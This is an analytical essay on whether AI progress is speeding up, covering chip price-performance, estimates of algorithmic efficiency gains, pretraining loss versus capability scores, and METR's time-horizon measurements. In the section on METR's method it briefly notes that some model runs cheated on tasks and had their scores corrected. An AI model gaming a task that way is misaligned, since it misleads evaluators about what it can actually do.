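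On a curve of this type, the doubling time shrinks by ε × ln 2 years every year. If it fell from three years to one over a century, which is roughly Kurzweil's range, ε would be about 0.03. Each doubling would then take only 2% less time than the one before, a slight acceleration that took a hundred years of data to find.

The shape of the bend is also uncertain. Nagy and colleagues tried two other curves, a double exponential like Kurzweil's and a pair of ordinary exponentials that meet at a corner. After a penalty for its extra parameters, the pair scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six series, though by margins too small to settle anything. A single corner would mean that growth sped up only once, and Nordhaus's wartime break would account for that. Nagy and colleagues were wary of this reading because, they pointed out, anyone who allows two trends has no reason to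 rule out a third. They also thought their estimated dates for infinite performance were far too uncertain to mean anything.

### What has happened since 2005

Kurzweil published his formula in 2005, so its forecast can be checked against later hardware. It predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2023. Figures collected in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, an essay sympathetic to the formula, show about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ at low precision for Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of that year. That is about 80 times below the forecast, and inflation explains less than a factor of two. Even steady exponential growth at the formula's 2005 doubling time would have reached about 3 × 10¹⁵.

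The gap has widened since then. The formula requires nearly ninefold growth between early 2023 and late 2025, but Epoch AI's sales data show 2.5-fold growth.

Nvidia's profit margins, which one commenter on the essay cited, explain part of the shortfall but not most of it. A chip that sells for several times its manufacturing cost delivers less performance per dollar than the technology allows. But Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI values them at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e does about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ eight-bit operations per second per $1,000, which was around 75 times below the curve when the chip appeared in 2024.

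Two other records from before the AI boom support the same conclusion. Denning (2017) plots the speed of the world's fastest computers, which rose a trillionfold between 1965 and 2015, doubling every 1.3 years. The plot is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate was nearly constant, so much of the acceleration in the century-long data must have happened earlier. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes trends that stopped or slowed. Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and designers began putting several processors on each chip instead. The capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

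A new technology could restart the long-run curve, as electronics did in the 1940s, but AI chips have not. They were a new kind of hardware and received more investment than any before them, yet their price-performance has grown more slowly than the rate Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000.

### A straight line that takes more and more people

Even steady exponential growth may take more and more research to sustain. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effort behind Moore's law. They divided the research spending of chip companies and their suppliers by the wages of skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could employ. This number rose 18-fold between the early 1970s and 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about 35% a year. By 2014, each researcher was contributing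 about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

If density doubled every two years for 43 years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each doubling took about 14% more researchers than the last. If the industry then stopped adding researchers, the next doubling might take two years, the one after that 2.3, and the sixth nearly four. Density would keep rising, but more slowly than any exponential. Some of the research went into improvements that transistor counts don't measure, such as lower power use, so this comparison may overstate how much harder each doubling became. Still, only a very large correction would eliminate an 18-fold rise.

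The finding contradicts Kurzweil's mechanism. In his equation the growth rate is proportional to the resources people put in, so 18 times as many researchers should have produced about 18 times the growth rate. In chip making, the growth rate didn't increase at all. Effort did grow, as Kurzweil said, but the remaining problems got harder, which offset the extra effort.

Wright's law, a rival to Moore's law, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. When production grows exponentially, both laws predict the same exponential fall in cost. A study by Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and others found that they fit past data equally well, as MIT News reported, so past prices alone can't show which is right. The two laws differ only when production changes pace. Under Wright's law, a long pause in chip buying would slow the fall in costs, whereas under Moore's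 law costs would keep falling at the same rate. Anyone who extrapolates the trend is therefore also assuming, usually without saying so, that the researchers, factories and orders behind it will keep multiplying. Factories alone would be expensive, since Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of building one doubles every three years. AI might eventually supply the extra researchers.

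### Gains that chips can make only once

Some of the recent progress in AI chips comes from changes that designers can't repeat. The clearest example is reducing the number of bits (binary digits) a chip uses to store each number. AI models work well with shorter, less precise numbers than scientific computing needs, and halving the length roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do per second. The usual formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats further.

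Recent chips are also more specialised. They contain tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and this operation makes up most of an AI model's computation. A commenter on the *Super-Exponential* essay listed the speeds of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, which show how much such design choices can change the speed figures for a single chip.

| How the RTX 4090 does the arithmetic | Trillion operations per second |
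|---|---|
| General-purpose circuits | 82 |
| Tensor cores, 16-bit numbers | 330 |
| Tensor cores, 8-bit numbers | 661 |
| The same, skipping half the numbers as zeros | 1,321 |

Performance figures for a single chip span a sixteenfold range. A trend line that starts with the lowest kind of figure and ends with the highest will look much steeper than the progress in the underlying chips. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman finds that performance per chip grew 36% a year with the format held at 16 bits, and says that tensor cores and better formats added to that growth.

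The step from the H100 to the B200 can be taken apart in the same way. The H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The B200 does 9,000 trillion 4-bit ones, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which is a gain of 4.5 times. Shorter numbers account for a factor of two. Most of the remaining factor of 2.3 comes from using two pieces of silicon in place of one, and that leaves a gain of roughly 14% for each piece. (Epoch AI's 49% a year is free of the first distortion, because it multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers.)

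Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a 12-fold gain in computation per watt over the last ten years to more efficient hardware, and a further 8-fold gain to shorter number formats. Together these make a 96-fold gain, or 58% a year, which is a doubling every 1.5 years. Without the shorter formats, growth would have been 28% a year, with a doubling every 2.8 years. Growth need not slow as soon as formats stop getting shorter, because in past cycles a new format took three or four years to spread, by Epoch AI's count, and developers who still train with longer numbers can still gain by switching.

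Counting arithmetic can also understate progress. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them, and the B200 moves data from memory 2.4 times as fast as the H100. Epoch AI's index of how well chips run AI agents accounts for memory and for communication between chips. On this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is probably more relevant to paid work. But it covers only one year, so it can't show whether growth is speeding up, and faster memory helps only until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

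## How fast do algorithms improve, and do their gains depend on hardware?

Chips have improved at a steady rate at best since about 2005, so any lasting acceleration would have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from algorithms. By the most cited estimate, the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by about two thirds every year, much faster than chips get cheaper. That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because later experiments suggest that much of the gain appears only on large computers and that much of the rest comes from better training data.

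### Before language models

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider compared algorithms with hardware by running logic-solving programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped roughly as much as two decades of better chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes this experiment in its review of earlier work.

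Katja Grace had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. She looked at logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. In most of them, the gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as the gains from hardware.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) surveyed more than 100 algorithm families, each consisting of all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. On problems with a million inputs, 30% to 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated. Better algorithms also mattered more on bigger problems. For example, replacing a sorting method that takes n² steps with one that takes n log₂ n steps cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 when n is a thousand and about 50,000 when n is a million.

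For image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months. They credited algorithms with 25% to 70% of the improvement, extra compute with 30% to 55%, and extra data with 10% to 30%. Algorithms and hardware again contributed about equally, though the ranges are wide.

### Estimating progress from two hundred language models

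Ho and colleagues applied the same method to language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A model's error is usually measured by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. The researchers collected over 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, on passages from Wikipedia and on an older collection called the Penn Treebank.

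They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it learns from:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then added time:

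L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. If a and b are positive, a newer model has a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The researchers mostly set E to zero because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

Yearly progress can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. One year of progress multiplies the data term by e^(−b), and doubling the data multiplies it by 2^(−β), so progress has the same effect as doubling the data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. In the first version of the paper, β was 0.040 and b was 0.036, which gives 0.77 years. For model size, α was 0.068 and a was 0.004, which gives 11.8 years. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the two rates add up to 1/0.77 + 1/11.8 = 1.38 doublings of compute a year, or one every 8.7 months.

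The fitted formula also implies that loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/20, so a difference in loss between two methods can be converted into a difference in compute. If an old method reaches a loss of 3.00 and a new one reaches 2.90 with the same compute, the old method would need (3.00/2.90)²⁰ = 1.97 times as much compute to reach 2.90. The new method therefore needs about half as much compute for the same loss.

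Raising the ratio to the twentieth power also magnifies errors in the loss. If the new model's loss were really 2.85, the saving would be 2.8-fold. An error of less than 2% would turn a year's progress into eight months' worth. Errors of that size are easy to make, since preparing the test text differently can shift the loss by about 0.1, according to Ho and colleagues.

In the final version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate that the required compute halved about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 90% confidence interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold yearly gain, and they regard the 64-fold figure with suspicion. The first version had a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval widened after they corrected errors in their data and included results from more of the alternative formulas they had tried.

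Their central estimate, extended over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, implies a gain of about 22,000 times. They never observed a gain of even 10,000 times between any two models. When they looked directly for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, they found that the compute needed halved every 11 to 17 months.

Another problem, raised by Parker Whitfill, is that the formula assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date, though some laboratories are ahead of others. In an Epoch AI newsletter, one of the paper's contributors accepts that this could make the true rate as much as nine times slower.

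The formula also assumes exponential progress, so the fit cannot show a smooth upward bend. Ho and colleagues did test for a single change of pace by allowing different rates before and after a chosen year. Progress looked much faster after the start of 2017, but only slightly faster after the other years they tried. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but their data were too sparse to rule out a weaker one.

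### One change of design on ever larger computers

A 22,000-fold gain should be traceable to particular inventions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small modern language model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

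Multiplying the separate gains also overestimated their combined effect. It predicted a 21.7-fold gain over a design from before 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Some improvements presumably fix the same weakness, so the second one adds less.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained two designs at a range of sizes. The older one, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer, which appeared in 2017 and underlies most of today's language models, can compare many tokens in a passage with one another at once. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Its advantage grew with the amount of training, and the researchers extended that trend to the training budgets of 2023.

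| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row shows the correction of a mistake. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Following the earlier advice wasted almost no compute on small models, but the waste increased with model size.

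For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms increased efficiency about 20 times from 2012 to 2023. Moore's law would give a 32-fold improvement over ten years, so developers with small computers gained less from better algorithms than from better chips. For the biggest developers, better algorithms increased efficiency thousands of times.

The total of 3,360 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions could fill the gap. Their figure of 352 is also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Budgets in 2023 were about 10²² FLOP, so the figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The team also acknowledges that more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. I trust the finding that the advantage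 grows with scale more than any particular estimate of its size.

### Why the two gains can't simply be multiplied

Suppose loss falls as C^(−p) for an old design and as C^(−q) for a new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. A developer using the old design would need compute proportional to C^(q/p) to match a new model trained with compute C. The new design's efficiency gain is therefore proportional to C^(q/p − 1), so it grows with C even if nobody improves the design further.

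An example from Gundlach and colleagues shows that correct measurements of an algorithm's efficiency can give different growth rates depending on the baseline. They consider a series of models that all use the same algorithm, a transformer with mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token. Each year's model has more training compute than the last, in line with the 4.1-fold yearly growth of notable models. The efficiency of the series grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at two times that of an ordinary transformer, so its growth by that measure is zero.

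Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, describes the past well enough. Forecasts that use it go wrong when they assume that efficiency improves with time regardless of compute. In the LSTM comparison, efficiency rose 63% as compute grew 4.1 times, so efficiency rose as compute to the power 0.35. The table applies both assumptions, that efficiency depends on time or that it depends on compute, to a future in which compute grows more slowly.

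| Yearly growth in training compute | Effective compute, if efficiency grows with time | Effective compute, if efficiency grows with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 times | 6.7 times | 6.7 times |
| 2 times | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| none | 1.6 times | none |

While compute grows at its usual pace, the two readings predict the same numbers, so they are hard to distinguish using historical data. Neither implies faster-than-exponential growth. If efficiency depends on compute, though, a slowdown in spending reduces some of the efficiency gain as well as the growth in hardware.

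### Discoveries that need a large computer

Developers may also need large computers to find better algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) divides algorithmic advances into two kinds. Compute-independent advances help small models and continue to help larger ones. Compute-dependent advances do little for small models, or even harm them, and are useful only with a lot of compute.

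Josephson's team tested several advances on a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Three compute-independent ones together improved training as much as 3.5 times the compute would have. Multi-query attention, a method that saves memory, brought no training gain at that size. Its inventors had also tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, and its value became clear only when models grew large enough to run short of memory. Josephson estimated that the transformer was equivalent to 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale, far more than any of the compute-independent advances.

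DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model built under American limits on chip exports, is good evidence that clever developers can manage with fewer chips than their rivals. Its final training run took 2.79 million hours of chip time, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek made up the difference with a mixture of experts, a more compact form of attention and less precise arithmetic. But the case offers little evidence about what developers could do with hardly any chips, because Josephson notes that the most valuable of these methods work best at scale, and 2.79 million hours is equivalent to running a single chip for 318 years.

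The researcher Tom Davidson objects that laboratories can try ideas on small models and extrapolate, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips. The LSTM experiments seem to favour Davidson somewhat, because the transformer's steeper curve was visible below 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can perform in minutes. But Gundlach and colleagues knew before they started which design had won, unlike a laboratory choosing among hundreds of untested ideas.

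### How much of the progress is better data?

Scale can't be the whole explanation, because models have also improved when training compute hardly grew. Epoch AI thinks better data explain those gains more naturally. The formula used by Ho and colleagues counts the amount of training text but not its quality, so if developers replace a billion tokens of junk with as many tokens of good explanations, the improvement shows up as a better algorithm. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post relaying an argument by Beren Millidge, objects to the term "algorithmic progress" for this reason, because it usually means whatever is left over after compute.

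Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation partly reuses computation that somebody has already done.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved scores as much as multiplying compute by 12.0 would, and the newer recipes as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

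Those factors multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing data and recipe together was 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years. As with the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the separate gains overstate the combined one. Patel and Han also warn that their models may be too small to benefit from the best recipes. They argue that many improvements to model design mattered because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, which small-scale tests can't detect. Large models may also benefit less from careful filtering, since they can learn from mediocre text as well.

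Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical. He guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put algorithmic progress at around fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them means it can use only 40% of their full speed, down from 60%. Its engineers then restore the figure to 60%. They might fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who multiplies it by the growth in chips counts the same gain twice.

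Byrnes checks these numbers against nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold, halving every nine months, which is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 2.5 to software that suits the chips better, and only 5 to better learning methods. He calls the split a guess, but it shows how cost can fall fast without fast progress in algorithms.

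*The Price of Progress*, a separate 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues that Byrnes quotes, estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running a model of a given quality. It uses openly available models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divides out the falling cost of hardware. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year. The match with the training estimates is partly a coincidence, because running a model and training it are different costs. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in price to distillation, which would mean that cheap small models keep improving largely because developers keep training expensive large ones.

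| Estimate | What improves | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, compared with an LSTM as budgets grow | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Small models at fixed compute, data included | 1.57 times |
| Byrnes | Core learning methods since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3 times |
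| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model of given quality | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including the stages after pretraining | about 10 times (2 to 50) |

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The lowest ones limit computing power to a small amount or exclude data, while the highest includes kinds of training that the others leave out. Epoch AI's newsletter presents its figure of ten times a year as a personal best guess. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which the newsletter says is hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are.

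### Gains that the loss doesn't register

Nearly all of these measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, which can make it far more capable without improving its text predictions. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures showing how large the difference can be.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models on a private test set drawn from its own code. He proposed that laboratories use such losses to agree on limits to development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that loss leaves out too much. He compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one number. The figures below come from a Chinese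 news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Their difference in loss is equivalent to less than 5% more compute by the conversion used earlier, though that conversion is only a rough guide on a different test set. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to the reinforcement learning that turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

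An estimate based only on loss would therefore miss most of the progress between GPT-4o and o3. Better algorithms didn't necessarily produce all of that progress, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Epoch AI finds too little public data on that compute to estimate a trend in reinforcement learning's efficiency. Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, so part of the gain shifted demand for hardware from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was worth ten times the pretraining compute but made the model substantially more expensive to run.

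Kaplan did release one figure that counts against a strict dependence on scale. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic launched in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many with far less. The largest models of 2025 had already passed that level. Anthropic's models still improved greatly over the year, so much of the improvement must have come from better data, better methods or both.

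OpenAI's losses are also the best recent evidence on whether pretraining is speeding up. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that it then barely moved for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. In 2026 it fell steeply, and OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

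A plateau followed by a steep drop looks more like a change of pace than a rate that keeps rising, and one year is too short to tell. The loss also depends on both compute and algorithms, so we can't tell from it which of them sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison.

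The loss also has a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and OpenAI does not know how high it is. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, while each small improvement brings a bigger jump in ability. If he is right, the same models' progress could appear to slow down when measured by loss but speed up when measured by ability.

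## Do test results show growth that is faster than exponential?

Two measures of what models can do, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, go back far enough to show a change in growth rate. Epoch AI computes the index from dozens of tests. Both measures have risen faster since about early 2024 than before, so one steady exponential no longer describes either of them well. It is much harder to tell whether growth has kept speeding up since then, partly because METR's tasks are now nearly too easy to measure the best models.

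### How METR turns task lengths into a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times that paid professionals in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity take to complete it. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one very slow person doesn't dominate. The tasks range from seconds to about 30 hours, and one of the longest is repairing the control program of a robot whose wheels slip.

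An AI model then gets the same instructions, with software that lets it run commands and see the results, and tries each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the model cheated, corrects their scores where necessary, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so it can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k).

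According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which makes k about 1. On a curve this shallow, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour and a 99% horizon of less than 2.5 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 2 hours, which models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

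### The doubling time has become shorter

METR's first analysis covered 11 leading models from 2019 to early 2025. Their 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, though the pace may have sped up to every four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, and retested 14 models (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
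|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth seems to get steadily faster towards the bottom of the table, but a single change of pace around 2024 could produce the same pattern, because every row includes the models of 2024 and 2025.

The new tasks also made growth since 2023 look faster, although the models themselves had not changed. METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and a line becomes steeper when its early points move down and its late points move up. (The first row barely changed because METR kept its old estimates for the oldest models.)

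The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the main results are that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

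That is about 110 days, longer than METR's earlier estimate of 89 days for models since 2024. The change of tasks may explain the difference, but if growth were superexponential, the later estimate should be shorter.

### How noisy the measurements are

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, which was only two months older, and many people took this as a sign of acceleration. But the ends of the confidence interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress even at the recent pace.

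The method needs tasks that the model fails, because those failures set an upper limit on the estimate. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Rein's colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next big model, to the chart at about 16 hours, and warned that the test's tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

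Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the other 26. These problems most affect the results for the last few models, and any recent bend in the curve depends on those results.

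### Which curves still fit

METR fitted three curves to its data up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected an S-curve mainly because growth had shown no sign of slowing.

Later results fit a single exponential less well. The 95% interval for the doubling time was 162 to 223 days for the whole period on the old tasks, and 107 to 161 days for models since 2023 on the new tasks. These intervals narrowly miss overlapping, whereas the intervals for the two periods did overlap when both were measured on the old tasks. The results for late 2026 strengthen the case against a single exponential. The next table starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025.

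| Growth from one hour in February 2025 | September 2026 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 39 hours | 390 hours |
| First doubling takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less | 37 hours | 2,200 hours |

GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reached a time horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. The seven-month trend is therefore much too slow, and the S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted, with its midpoint in June 2025, is also wrong. The faster exponential and the superexponential rule from Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast both match the result almost exactly. Their predictions differ by only 5% now but will differ more than fivefold a year later, so even a noisy test should distinguish them by late 2027, provided METR has long enough tasks.

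### What the critics say about METR's chart

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the tasks and also argues that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers. METR replies that it contracts skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience and mostly attended highly ranked universities. It concedes that their times are probably too long, because newcomers to a project work more slowly than people who know it. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, mentions that one of the original paper's authors has answered the critics and believes its central findings hold up.

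Such an error could look like acceleration if it grows with task length, but not if it is proportionally the same at every length. If every human time were three times the true value, every horizon would be too, and correcting the error would lower the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope. But suppose METR's estimates are accurate for short tasks and double the true values for the 26 long tasks that nobody was timed on. The strongest models would then gain up to one extra doubling, worth three or four months of progress, and the chart would show a false speed-up.

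Witkin also complains that the tasks are unrealistic, and METR largely agrees. A program can mark every task in the older sets. None involves dealing with other people or competing programs, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR tried to fill this gap in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are first measurements, so they don't show a trend yet.

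In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a looser version of the method to areas outside programming, such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but from very different starting points. METR expects time horizons across all paid tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that 50% success is too low a bar when reliability is the technology's main weakness. At 80%, the horizon of Mythos Preview was only about 4 hours. This is a strong objection to using the 50% horizon to judge what a company can delegate, but it casts little doubt on the growth rate, because in METR's original data the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

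METR expects the same trend at a 99% success rate, but says that measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Marcus correctly notes that the old tasks can still measure much more improvement at an 80% success rate, so that version of the chart should stay usable for longer.

He also suspects that much of the recent gain comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than from larger models. Employers have no reason to care about the source, but forecasters do, because some of those tools may provide only a one-time gain.

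### One score from many tests

Ordinary tests quickly stop being useful for measuring progress. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. By 2025 the best models had levelled off near 90%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. To track progress for longer, researchers have to link old tests to new ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They gathered 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the overlaps were enough to put everything on one scale. For each model m and test b, they assumed

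score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both using WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense.

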